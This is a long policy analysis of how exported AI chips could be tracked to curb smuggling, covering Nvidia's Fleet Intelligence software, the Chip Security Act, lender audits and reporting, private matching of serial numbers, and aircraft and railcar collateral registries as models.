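The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives seem to have taken a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* interview, Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

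Nvidia had already built something similar. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia announced a tool named Fleet Intelligence that same month, December 2025, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026).

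Less than a year later, on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced a larger export compliance program that will require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to show where their GPUs are. The announcement came the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. The software estimates location from communication delays and from data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) reports that the records feed into audits by the Commerce Department's export bureau.

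Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free and open source, so outside experts can look for security holes (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with an office in Malaysia, told Martin he worried that the new export rules would slow down honest customers. But he said his company would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped those customers get approval for GPUs.

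Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, now requires neoclouds to use location tracking, so it is hard to keep calling tracking infeasible. But coverage is still small. Fleet Intelligence monitors a little over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as may have secured CoreWeave's first big loan in 2023. Because the requirement applies to neoclouds, it would not cover a front company that claimed to want the chips for its own use. The software also could not track chips that smugglers diverted before anyone installed it. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after shipment, which should help with both problems.

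Nvidia also profits from the sales it polices. A government-run check would not have that conflict of interest, which remains one of the better arguments for a law.

### The Chip Security Act from May 2025 to December 2026

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A draft from July of that year accepted on-site audits and periodic certifications as well as technical checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026, with much more time for the Commerce Department to act. Rehman, a blogger who wants faster action, compared the deadlines with those of the original bill:

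| What Commerce must or may do | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Require reports of possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Must, if it finds them appropriate | May, within two years of the assessment |

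If the March version became law in December 2026, exporters might not need even a basic mechanism until December 2027, and Commerce could wait until the end of 2030 to require stronger ones, though it could move faster. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry explains the delay. The same version would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which would come close to a chip registry.

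An amendment from June 2026 begins with an assessment. In July, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

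On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a *Politico* report that called the endorsement significant. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text of the defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the bill.

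### Could a lender's audit satisfy the act?

Faisal describes the act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", and lenders' inspectors could do the latter. The March version more specifically defines a chip security mechanism to include "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination". The definition, as Rehman quotes it, does not restrict who carries them out, so audits by a lender's inspector could qualify, but Commerce would decide which mechanisms to accept.

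The lender would have to do more than CoreWeave's lenders do now, because the act calls for reliable evidence about diversion and counting racks would not be enough. Someone would also have to tell the Commerce Department when an audit failed to account for a chip, and the audits would have to continue after the loan ends.

Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler could hide the evidence before the inspectors arrived. This objection applies especially to lenders. CoreWeave's May 2026 agreement gives the borrower reasonable notice of every visit. A lender's audit under those terms might satisfy the wording of the act but miss the chips the act is meant to find.

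The July 2025 draft would probably have been easier to satisfy, because it also accepted periodic certifications. A borrower that already sends its lenders a quarterly report could have added a signed statement about where its chips were, though a smuggler could have signed a false one. Under the June 2026 amendment, a lender could offer its audit methods as evidence during the assessment, but would not know whether they counted until Commerce set its requirements.

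The March version applies only to chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country, so a data center in Texas would have no requirement for a lender's audit to meet. For a financed data center in Malaysia, the simplest arrangement might be to hire one independent auditor, who would check individual serial numbers without warning and send the same report to the lender and to Commerce.

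## The case against making lenders report on chips

A neocloud might not mind if an auditor counted its servers for the lender, but it could have good reasons to object if the Commerce Department got the same report. Its loan file lists its customers and the addresses of its data centers, and shows roughly how many chips it owns. If the government collected such files from every lender, it would also create a list that foreign spies would want.

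A reporting duty could also change who gets loans. A lender that expects blame for missing chips may turn away honest borrowers, and borrowers who dislike reporting may borrow abroad. Opponents can therefore argue that the government should question the companies that export and own the chips rather than lenders.

How serious these problems are depends partly on what lenders have to report. A government could require only the number of chips in each country, a report when chips move or go missing, or scrambled serial numbers. These designs would do a lot to protect privacy but much less to keep honest borrowers from leaving their lenders.

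### What a loan file reveals

CoreWeave redacted the landlords, customers and sites from the public copy of its May 2026 loan agreement, saying that publishing such details "would likely cause competitive harm". The borrower can also bar its competitors from becoming lenders, and can add names to the list of barred companies later.

This worry is reasonable. If a rival learned that a neocloud had 10,000 GPUs in one building, all rented to a customer whose contract ends in March 2028, the rival could offer that customer a lower price in late 2027, when the neocloud was trying to renew. Disclosure could also hurt customers, because an AI developer's competitors could use the size of its cluster to estimate how large a model it was preparing to train.

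An export agency doesn't need most of this to check whether chips are still in a country where they are allowed. A lender could report that a borrower has 4,000 H100s in Malaysia and 6,000 in Japan without giving an address or a customer's name. The agency could then compare the Malaysian figure with the number of chips it had licensed the borrower to import there. A shortfall might only mean that the borrower had paid cash for the rest, but the agency would know whom to ask.

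Reporting chip counts by country gives companies less confidentiality in a small market. If a neocloud has only one data center in Malaysia, its count for Malaysia is the count for that building, and two consecutive reports would show how fast that count is growing. The agency could publish only combined totals for several borrowers, or nothing at all, but its officials would still see each figure.

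### What the law protects now

CoreWeave's lenders promised to keep the borrower's information confidential, but they may disclose it when a law, a court or a regulator requires them to. If a lender receives a subpoena, it must promptly tell the borrower where practicable, so the borrower can ask a court to limit what the lender hands over. The lender doesn't have to give this notice when the request comes from bank examiners. The agreement also allows individuals to report suspected violations to the government without telling anyone.

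A law that required lenders to report on chips would therefore not put them in breach of CoreWeave's agreement. Lenders would have less protection under a voluntary scheme. The agreement has an exception for "reporting or review procedures" to government authorities, but a borrower could argue that this covers only ordinary bank supervision, and that any other reporting needs its written consent.

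The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires federal officials to notify customers before obtaining their bank records, gives companies little protection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Customers and Persons Covered*, an archived manual for prosecutors, the act covers only individuals and partnerships of five or fewer individuals. Two federal appeals courts held in the 1980s that a corporation was not a customer under the act. The eCFR (1996), the online edition of federal regulations, defines a person the same way as the manual. So a neocloud's special-purpose company can't use the act to keep officials from obtaining its loan file. Even a founder's personal guarantee of the company's loan would probably be unprotected, since, according to the manual, the act doesn't cover loan guarantees in company accounts.

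Suspicious activity reports are much more secret. A bank must file one with the Treasury when it has reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves the proceeds of crime or an attempt to evade the law. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* bars the bank from telling the borrower about the report and requires it to withhold the report in a private lawsuit, even under subpoena. Officials may not release it in response to a public records request either. This secrecy helps investigators more than borrowers, because it covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the loan papers behind it.

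US authorities already have several ways to get loan records:

- The Commerce Department can demand records from anyone subject to the export control statute, under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section. BIS's *Producing and inspecting records* describes the usual procedure at the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Officials first ask for records that export rules require a company to keep, and they can issue a subpoena if it does not cooperate.
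- Law enforcement agencies can ask a bank for the documents that support a suspicious activity report, and the bank has to provide them.
- Bank examiners can read loan files as part of their normal supervision.
- Banks can volunteer information about a possible violation, and the eCFR rule protects them from liability for doing so.
- Prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena in a criminal investigation.

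Opponents of a reporting duty can fairly say that an investigator who suspects a borrower can already get its loan file, though there are some gaps. The BIS procedure applies to people and companies in the United States, and a lender might dispute whether export rules require anyone to keep a list of racks in Texas. The suspicious activity rule above applies to banks, but investment firms led CoreWeave's first large loan.

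The bigger gap is that officials usually need to suspect someone before they know which file to request. A reporting duty would mainly give them regular information about borrowers nobody suspects. That could help them find a smuggler they had never heard of, but most of the intrusion would fall on honest companies.

### What aircraft owners can keep private

Aircraft owners have a similar dispute with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which keeps a public registry of who owns each aircraft. Anyone who combines a registry entry with a flight-tracking website may be able to follow the owner's travel. Congress responded in 2024 by letting private owners request some privacy. They have been able to do so since March 28, 2025, according to *Business Aviation Makes Progress on Security* (2025) from NBAA, the business aviation trade association.

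Aircraft owners can currently ask the FAA to withhold their names and addresses from the public by signing a request that identifies the aircraft and uploading it to the registry's website (FAA, *Request to Withhold Aircraft Ownership Data*). The FAA keeps the information in its own records. The aircraft must be in private use, which excludes government bodies and owners who offer flights to the public. The FAA has also sought views on removing owners' data more widely, in its *Request for Comment to Withhold Certain Aircraft Registration Information from Public Dissemination*. It was still considering this in August 2026, according to *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data* (Ryan, 2026).

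Four aviation groups want the FAA to go further. In a July 31 letter, AOPA's *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2026), they note that owners must provide their details to register, and argue that the government should use this information only for purposes compatible with the one for which it was collected. A neocloud could make much the same argument about a list of racks it gave its lender to secure a loan.

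The groups still accept that government agencies may need the data. They object to strangers reading it, and a chip registry open only to officials would avoid most of that problem. The FAA's terms are also an awkward precedent for neoclouds, because an airline cannot use them to hide its name when it sells flights to the public. A neocloud that sells computing power to the public looks more like an airline than like the owner of a private jet.

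### One record of every cluster

Security is a better reason for a neocloud to want secrecy. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of addresses, chip counts and customers to decide which data centers to infiltrate or, in a war, attack.

Thieves would probably use the list to target deliveries rather than data centers. At $50,000 per GPU, a rack of 72 is worth $3.6 million, but it weighs more than a ton and stands in a guarded building. A truck on its way there is easier to rob, so delivery dates may be more sensitive than addresses. Large data centers are hard to hide anyway, because they need planning permission and a lot of electricity.

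Many people can already see loan data, so a spy interested in a single borrower such as CoreWeave would have many people to approach. CoreWeave's May agreement lets the agent post the borrower's reports for the lenders on a file-sharing service such as IntraLinks or SyndTrak. The agent does not warrant the service or accept liability for losses from sending the reports over the internet. Six of the 13 banks that arranged or marketed the loan belong to foreign groups. Lenders may also share confidential information with insurers, rating agencies and possible buyers of the loan, all of whom must keep it confidential.

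A pooled government record could reveal every lender's loans to a spy, while a break-in at one lender would reveal only that lender's. The government could avoid most of this risk by leaving the records with lenders and asking for a report only when equipment is missing or has moved without approval. It would then hold no location data on borrowers whose chips stayed where they should be.

A lender might report nothing because all the chips are there or because nobody looked. To show which, the lender could send a short statement each quarter giving the date of the last check, how many serial numbers the inspector looked for and how many were missing. If inspectors checked the same number of chips at every site, the statement would not reveal the size of the cluster. CoreWeave's lenders would need new terms before they could sign such a statement, since the main articles of the May agreement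 let them visit but do not require anyone to count the chips.

A pooled record might not survive a change in politics either. In August 2026 the Treasury permanently ended a requirement for US companies to report their real owners to a federal database, and announced that it would delete what Americans had already filed (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). State attorneys general are suing, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the requirement could return if they win. Lenders could spend years setting up chip reports, only for the government to delete them. But the Treasury's deletion also makes lenders' own files more useful to investigators, because lenders must still identify a borrower's direct and indirect owners, as the May agreement notes.

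### Matching serial numbers in secret

Suppose officials seize 200 smuggled GPUs and want to know whether any of them were collateral for a loan. They could ask every lender for its full list of serial numbers, but this would recreate the pooled record.

Hashing might be an easy way to avoid this problem. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same serial number always gives the same hash, and running the function backward is impractical. Each lender could send the agency hashes of its serial numbers, and the agency would hash the serial numbers of seized chips and look for matches.

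Plain hashing protects very little here because serial numbers are easy to guess. If a serial number has 13 digits and the first three are the same for a whole product line, there are only 10 billion possibilities. One modern GPU can compute billions of hashes per second with common algorithms, so anyone who stole the list could hash every possible serial number within seconds and see which ones were on it. Adding the same published word to each number before hashing would not help, since the thief could add it too.

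A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a thief who stole the hashes without the key could not test even one guess. Anyone who has the key can still try all 10 billion serial numbers, so if the export agency holds it, the lenders are protected from hackers but not from the agency.

An independent body could hold the key and limit how many numbers the agency may check. Another option, called private set intersection, gives each side its own secret. In a simple version:

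1. The lender turns each serial number *s* into a number *H(s)*, raises it to a secret power *a*, and sends the agency *H(s)ᵃ*.
2. The agency raises what it received to its own secret power *b*, which gives *H(s)ᵃᵇ*.
3. For each seized number *t*, the agency sends the lender *H(t)ᵇ*. The lender raises this to the power *a* and returns *H(t)ᵇᵃ*.
4. The order of the powers makes no difference, so if *s* and *t* are the same number, the two results are equal and the agency sees a match.

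The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody knows a practical way to work out *a* from *H(s)ᵃ*. Apart from the matches, the agency learns only the length of the lender's list. The agency could still cheat by entering all 10 billion possible serial numbers as if they came from seized chips, so lenders would need to cap the number of checks, perhaps at a few thousand a month.

The method also needs clean data. If one lender types a hyphen in a serial number and another leaves it out, the hashes will not match. A lender that has only rack numbers could not match a loose GPU. A match also shows only that a number is on both lists. If the chip is already in an evidence room, a match is good evidence that the borrower lost or sold it, but somebody had to find the chip first. Lenders might like the system because they could use it to discover that a borrower had pledged the same rack twice.

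### Refusing honest borrowers

None of these designs changes what the lender knows, and that knowledge exposes it to blame under General Prohibition 10. In BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024), knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. If a bank can't resolve certain warning signs, BIS recommends that it stop dealing with the companies involved.

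One of those signs is a customer's refusal to give details about end users, but an honest neocloud might refuse because its own customers insist on secrecy. BIS may also respond to a suspicious activity report by giving the bank information that establishes a violation. It then expects the bank to avoid servicing the goods in future, even if that means dropping the customer.

Lawyers expect more pressure of this kind. Tamer Soliman, a trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official*, said BIS was starting to treat the financial sector as "eyes and ears". Thea Kendler, who used to run export administration at BIS, noted that the bureau can penalize companies that break the rules unknowingly, although General Prohibition 10 requires knowledge.

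Suppose a cautious bank would earn $2 million from a loan to a small Malaysian neocloud, but sees a 2 percent chance of a smuggling scandal that would cost it $200 million. The expected cost is $4 million, so the bank refuses. If 50 similar companies apply, it refuses all 50, although it expects about 49 of them to be honest.

A duty to look for missing chips could make this worse, because every discrepancy might give the lender knowledge it would rather not have. The government could help by asking lenders to report only counts and discrepancies, not to judge whether a borrower is a smuggler. It could also promise not to penalize a lender that reports promptly and keeps collecting payments while officials investigate. If that cut the cost of a scandal to $50 million, the expected cost in the example would fall to $1 million and the bank would lend. But BIS does not generally authorize transactions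 that General Prohibition 10 forbids, so this would need a policy change. Even then, a bank might not want to be publicly associated with a smuggler.

### Moving to other lenders

Some borrowers would look for a lender that does not have to report. If that lender charged an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest, a $1 billion loan would cost $2.5 million more a year. An honest neocloud that spent $500,000 a year on reporting would save money by staying with its existing lender, but a company that planned to sell its chips in China would be willing to pay the extra interest. A reporting duty that applied only to US lenders might therefore miss the borrowers it was meant to catch while still covering most honest ones.

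On paper, General Prohibition 10 applies to lenders wherever they have their headquarters, according to BIS. Large foreign banks would probably take this seriously because many of them do business in New York. But a small regional lender with no American business has much less to fear from a US subpoena.

The government could close part of this gap by attaching the reporting duty to the chips. An export license could require regular reports from an approved inspector, whoever paid for the servers. Borrowers then couldn't avoid the duty by switching lenders or paying cash, at least for chips that need a license. But the duty would fall on the owner, and the lender would be at most a convenient source for the report. That is close to what opponents of lender reporting want.

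Customers' identities are harder to deal with. To enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access, officials need to know who is renting the chips, but counts by country, reports of missing equipment and matched serial numbers all leave this out. A lender could report only the customers that appear to fall under the rule, but it would have to investigate all of them first, and it would again have a reason to refuse any borrower whose customers were hard to check.

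## How collateral registries identify chips, aircraft and railcars

Lenders file financing statements, which are public notices of their claims on collateral. An export agency could read these without a subpoena or the lender's help. If each statement identified the chips and gave their address, the agency would need the lender's private files much less.

Notices for AI chips usually don't identify each chip or give its location. Creditors who finance aircraft and railcars do identify each machine, so a registry could probably do the same for chips. But the registry of claims doesn't show where an aircraft or railcar is today, so anyone who wants to know must look elsewhere.

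### What a financing statement contains

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code sets the rules for financing statements, and each state has enacted its own version. Under Delaware Code's *Article 9. Secured Transactions*, a financing statement is sufficient if it names the debtor, names the creditor or its representative, and indicates the collateral. The filing office also asks for mailing addresses. The creditor may describe the collateral as "all assets", so a bank could protect its claim over 50,000 GPUs without mentioning them in the filing.

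Lenders have good reasons to describe collateral so briefly. If a lender lists the serial numbers of 10,000 GPUs and the borrower later replaces 100 faulty ones, the filing doesn't cover the replacements until the lender amends it. An amendment that adds collateral takes effect only from the day it is filed, and another creditor could file a claim before then. The description "all assets" covers replacements automatically and avoids the risk of mistyped serial numbers. A vague description is therefore often safest for the lender, but it gives a government the least help in tracking chips.

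The filing office indexes each notice by the debtor's name. For a company, this must be the exact name on its public formation record, not a trade name. The office can also retrieve a notice by its file number, but Article 9 does not require an index of serial numbers. An investigator who finds a GPU in a Shenzhen warehouse therefore can't look up the lender by serial number, and would first have to guess who borrowed the money.

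The place of filing reveals little about where the equipment is, because lenders file in the borrower's state of formation. In an example from the American Bankruptcy Institute, a lender to a Delaware debtor with equipment in Alaska would file in Delaware, although Alaska's law would still decide some disputes over priority. If a foreign borrower's home country has no general public system for recording lenders' claims, the Delaware Code treats the borrower as located in the District of Columbia, even if it has no office there.

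Before states revised Article 9 around 2001, lenders generally had to file wherever the equipment was. In MPM's *Where to File* (2024), a Kentucky lawyer recalls one deal that needed 48 financing statements across 36 states, because 12 of them required both a local and a central filing. The fees and many of the forms also differed. Filing is much easier now, but searchers can no longer use the state of filing as a rough guide to where the equipment is.

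Equipment attached to a building is a partial exception. A creditor can make a "fixture filing" in the local land records, which must describe the real estate. Servers slide out of their racks, so they probably do not count as fixtures, but some of the power and cooling equipment around them might. An investigator who knew the borrower's name could look for such filings in counties with large data centers. There may be none, because a lender can instead cover fixtures with an ordinary financing statement if it accepts weaker protection against others with a claim on the building.

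### A search for CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC

The borrower in CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan of May 2026 is CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, a Delaware company. Someone looking for the lenders' claim should therefore search in Delaware, not in New Jersey, where CoreWeave has its headquarters, or in the states that host the servers.

The search should find a financing statement, because the loan agreement required every filing needed to protect the lenders' claim. The notice would probably show:

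- the borrower's name and mailing address
- U.S. Bank Trust Company, the collateral agent, as the secured party
- a short description of the collateral, quite possibly "all assets"
- the file number and the date and time of filing

The notice could name a representative instead of the lenders, and it would not have to state the loan size, the customers, the number of GPUs or the data center addresses. It would not prove that the borrower had bought any servers, since a creditor may file before the parties sign a loan agreement. In May 2026, Delaware charged at most $100 for an online filing, even for a claim over billions of dollars of equipment.

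The searcher would also need the names of several related companies. The loan agreement lists an intermediate Delaware company, DDTL V Intermediate, LLC, which holds shares in a Canadian business. According to CoreWeave, the $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 is secured on the assets of CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, LLC. CoreWeave announced that the August loan went through CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V, LLC, which a search for "DDTL V" might well miss. CoreWeave is a public company and discloses these names to investors, but a privately owned neocloud might not disclose them to anyone outside the deal.

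Canadian filings for the loan could reveal slightly more. The agreement calls for CoreWeave and its subsidiaries to file under the Personal Property Security Acts, Canada's counterpart to Article 9. In most provinces, the filing for ordinary equipment belongs in the province where the equipment is located. A filing in British Columbia would therefore be evidence of servers there, but only weak evidence, because a careful lender might file in several provinces to be safe.

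Loan contracts can include more detail about location than the public notices do. For example, an amendment to an earlier loan to CoreWeave refers to GPU servers that the parent company might hold in Sweden. An investigator would learn this from the company's securities filings, because a Delaware financing statement would not need to mention Sweden.

Officials who don't know the borrower's name could search the whole registry. Delaware may sell the public copies of all its financing statements in bulk, as often as every week. An agency could buy them and search for "GPU" or "Nvidia". It could also list every debtor that had pledged assets to a bank known for financing chips, then ask those companies about their hardware. Borrowers with "all assets" notices from other lenders would be easy to miss, but this would be a cheap way to find some neoclouds unknown to the agency.

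The results could be out of date in several ways:

- **Expired notices.** A financing statement lasts five years unless the creditor continues it during the last six months. If U.S. Bank filed on May 15, 2026, the notice would lapse on May 15, 2031, six months before the loan that CoreWeave described falls due. The creditor will therefore need to file a continuation. Delaware has to keep a lapsed notice for only one more year.
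- **Old claims.** When a borrower repays, the creditor has 20 days to end the notice or send the borrower the form to do so, but only after the borrower demands it in writing. If the borrower forgets, the notice may stay on file as though the lender still had a claim.
- **Former creditors.** According to Delaware Division of Corporations' *Uniform Commercial Code*, search listings show a creditor that takes over a claim as "Added" but do not show the old one as "Removed".

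A sale can also make the record misleading. If a borrower secretly sold a rack to a reseller, the lender's claim would normally follow the rack and the original notice would still be effective, but a bank searching under the reseller's name would not find that notice. *Asset Identification Under the Cape Town Convention and Protocols* (Goode, 2018) identifies this as the main drawback of indexing claims by debtor. An index of machines would show every claim on the rack, regardless of who had pledged it.

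### How aircraft registries identify each machine

The FAA indexes its records by aircraft, registering each one's owner and recording the loans and leases secured on it. Federal recording systems of this kind take precedence over Article 9, so a financing statement filed in Delaware would not be enough to protect a bank's claim over a Boeing.

Aircraft also cross borders, and a creditor's claim that is good in one country may have little value in another. The Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty, addressed this by creating a common type of claim, the "international interest", and an electronic International Registry to record it. Its rules for aircraft took effect in 2006.

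According to Goode, a bank that lends an airline the money for a twin-engine jet must register its claims over the airframe and each engine separately. It identifies each part by manufacturer, model and serial number. The airline must consent electronically. For a US-registered airframe, the parties also send documents to the FAA, which is the US entry point to the International Registry.

Typing errors could easily ruin such a system, so the registry gets lists of serial numbers from the manufacturers in advance, and the bank has to choose a number from a menu. The bank may type in a number only if the aircraft or engine is not on the list.

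Goode recalls a case he investigated as a young lawyer that shows what can happen without such a check. A Scottish dealer sold pedigree cows to a finance company, which then rented them out. When renters stopped paying, the company could not match the numbers in its contracts with those in the herd book, because the contracts listed the chassis numbers of a fleet of Austin Seven cars.

As with financing statements, the first creditor to file has priority. A bank that registers at 10:02 ranks ahead of one that registers at 10:03, even if the second bank made its loan first. Lenders in a complicated deal can agree on the order of their claims in an electronic "closing room" before they send anything to the registry. By August 2016, the system had handled about 825,000 registrations and 906,000 searches, and Goode reports that nobody had made a claim against the registrar for an error or malfunction.

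A creditor can also obtain an Irrevocable De-registration and Export Request Authorisation (IDERA), a form that the airline signs in advance and lodges with the country's aviation authority. If the airline defaults, the creditor can ask the authority to take the aircraft off the national register and let it leave the country. The airline can't cancel the form without the creditor's consent.

An IDERA is useful only if local officials honor it. The Aviation Working Group, which represents aircraft manufacturers, lessors and lenders, publishes a guide for aviation authorities and an index of how well countries comply with the treaty. Compliance can fail badly, as it did when Russia kept leased Western aircraft after 2022.

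Chip lenders could ask for an authority similar to an IDERA, signed by the borrower and acknowledged by the data center's operator, to remove servers after a default. It would probably be weaker. An airline needs a valid national registration to fly an aircraft legally, so a creditor that can end that registration has power over the airline. A GPU will run without registration unless its manufacturer has built in a license check.

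### Hidden owners in the FAA registry

A registry can identify a machine correctly and still leave officials unsure who controls it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found this problem in the FAA's registry of about 300,000 civil aircraft. Its *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020) reports that the FAA generally relied on applicants to certify their own eligibility and did not verify their identity, ownership or address. Registration cost $5 for three years, so the fees provided little money for checks.

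Aircraft owners can hide by registering through a shell company, or through a trust whose American trustee holds the aircraft on behalf of a foreigner. They can also give the address of an agent that receives mail for many companies, or pay somebody else to appear as the owner. GAO's *Aircraft Registrations* (2024) describes a Malaysian money laundering case in which an aircraft's owner used several intermediaries in different countries. The US government eventually took the aircraft.

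These tricks can hurt lenders too. In one GAO case study, a broker fraudulently registered several aircraft as part of a bank loan fraud. In another, a foreign government operated a US-registered aircraft for nearly a year until it crashed. The serial number in such a case may be correct, but it leads investigators to the name on the registration form rather than to whoever is using the aircraft.

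GAO made 15 recommendations and the FAA agreed with all of them, but 12 were still open in April 2024. By about May 2025 the number had fallen to 11, after GAO accepted that the FAA had made its ownership files electronically searchable. The FAA's newer online system, in use since December 2022, sends applicants' information to an outside service for checking. The system permanently saves only an individual's name, physical address and statement of citizenship, so investigators may not be able to see what the service checked.

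Chip financing also separates owners from users, as in xAI's Colossus 2 lease. An export agency might learn very little from a chip registry that copied the FAA's form, even if the registry listed the owning company accurately. The registry would also have to collect the names of the people who own or control the company and of whoever operates the servers, and someone would have to verify them.

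### Railcar numbers and trackside readers

Railcars resemble servers more than aircraft do. Companies own railcars in large fleets, each car is worth far less than an airliner, and workers replace parts on them. Creditors in the United States record loans and leases on railcars with the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railroad regulator. One filing protects the claim nationwide. The creditor files the contract or a short memorandum of it, usually with a list of the cars.

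The list identifies each railcar by the letters and number on its side. This works well for daily operations but less well for a permanent record. According to Goode, the North American equipment register, Umler, reuses numbers, and a car can get a new number after a sale or a major rebuild. Some older cars never had a manufacturer's serial number.

The Luxembourg Rail Protocol, which extends the Cape Town Convention to trains, gives each vehicle a permanent number. The protocol dates from 2007 and has been in force since 2024. Its registrar issues a 20-digit number, ending in a check digit that helps catch typing errors. The other 19 digits carry no information about the vehicle's type, owner or country, so the number can stay the same when any of these change. A chip registry could copy this. If a GPU's number included its data center or rack position, the number would be wrong after every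 move.

Fleet owners did not want to make thousands of separate filings, so the rail rules allow group registration, in which a creditor covers many vehicles with one filing that identifies each of them. For trains with sections that workers can swap during maintenance, draft regulations treated each replaceable section as a separate item, but if the whole vehicle secures the loan, the creditor uses the whole vehicle's number.

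None of this shows where a railcar is. North American railroads track location with radio tags on the cars. A trackside scanner reads the car's letters and number as it passes, and the railroad adds the time and place. Industry systems then send these sightings to the car's owner and other authorized users. A leasing company can learn that its tank car passed through Kansas City this morning, even if the car's filing with the Surface Transportation Board hasn't changed in ten years. Some owners add satellite trackers for more frequent updates.

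### Claims in one system, locations in another

The table compares what a searcher can usually learn about each type of equipment.

| | AI chips: state financing statement | Aircraft: FAA and International Registry | Railcars: Surface Transportation Board and Luxembourg registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit identified** | Often none, because "all assets" is enough | Airframe, engine or helicopter, by manufacturer, model and serial number | Vehicle, by the number on its side or a permanent 20-digit number |
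| **Owner shown** | Borrower's legal name, but not the people behind it | Registered owner at the FAA, who may be a trustee or shell company | Parties to the loan or lease |
| **Creditor shown** | Yes, or its agent | Yes | Yes |
| **Location shown** | No | No, only the country of registration and the owner's address | No |
| **Duty to update** | Creditor must continue the notice every five years to keep its priority | Owner must renew FAA registration and report a new address, but not each flight | No duty to report each movement |

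Aircraft registries could not usefully record location, since an airliner may visit four countries in a day. Its position comes from radar and from signals it broadcasts, which flight-tracking websites collect. The websites' operators have no reason to record which bank financed the aircraft, so anyone who wants to know both its location and its lender has to match tracking data to registry records, usually through the aircraft's registration number.

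Chips move much less often, so a financing statement could list their address, but the law would have to settle what happens when that address becomes wrong. Under the Delaware Code, a notice generally remains effective even if information in it later becomes seriously misleading. The main exception is a change in the debtor's name, and even then the lender keeps its priority over equipment the borrower already had. This protects lenders from dishonest borrowers, who could defeat a $3 billion claim by moving the servers overnight if an outdated address ended the lender's priority.

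If a wrong address had no effect on priority, lenders would have little reason to correct it. An export agency could fine them, but that would create the kind of reporting scheme lenders oppose. It seems better to record the lender's claim and the chip's location separately, as the aircraft and rail industries do, and link the two by the chip's serial number. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software or an inspector's report could supply the location.

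### Could chips have a registry of this kind?

Identifying the chips would be easier than the other parts of tracking them. New GPUs have serial numbers, and some have built-in identity keys, so they are easier to identify than old railcars. Nvidia and a few other designers could upload their chips' serial numbers to the registry in advance, as aircraft manufacturers do, so a borrower could not easily register chips that did not exist.

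At $50,000 per GPU, SpaceX's lease of up to $51.3 billion would cover about a million GPUs, or somewhat fewer if part of the money goes to other equipment. This deal alone could need more entries than the aircraft registry handled in its first ten years. An electronic registry with group filing should be able to handle that many, since the creditor could upload a spreadsheet.

Cost is a bigger concern. Goode puts the value of the aircraft deals in the registry by 2016 at between $500 billion and $1 trillion, or roughly $600,000 to $1.2 million per registration, so a $100 fee would be trivial. Registering 10,000 GPUs at $100 each would cost the lender $1 million, compared with at most $100 for one "all assets" notice in Delaware. The $1 million is only 0.2 percent of the value of the chips, but lenders would rather not pay it for information they mostly don't need.

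The fee would also cover fewer years of use, since neoclouds depreciate GPUs over four to six years, while an airliner may fly for 25. A registry would have to charge much less per chip or register units larger than a single chip.

The rack is the obvious unit to register, since CoreWeave's lenders already receive rack serial numbers. But a rack's serial number would not show whether GPUs had been stolen from it. Lenders might accept this risk, because a few missing GPUs would hardly affect repayment, but an export agency would be using the registry to detect missing GPUs.

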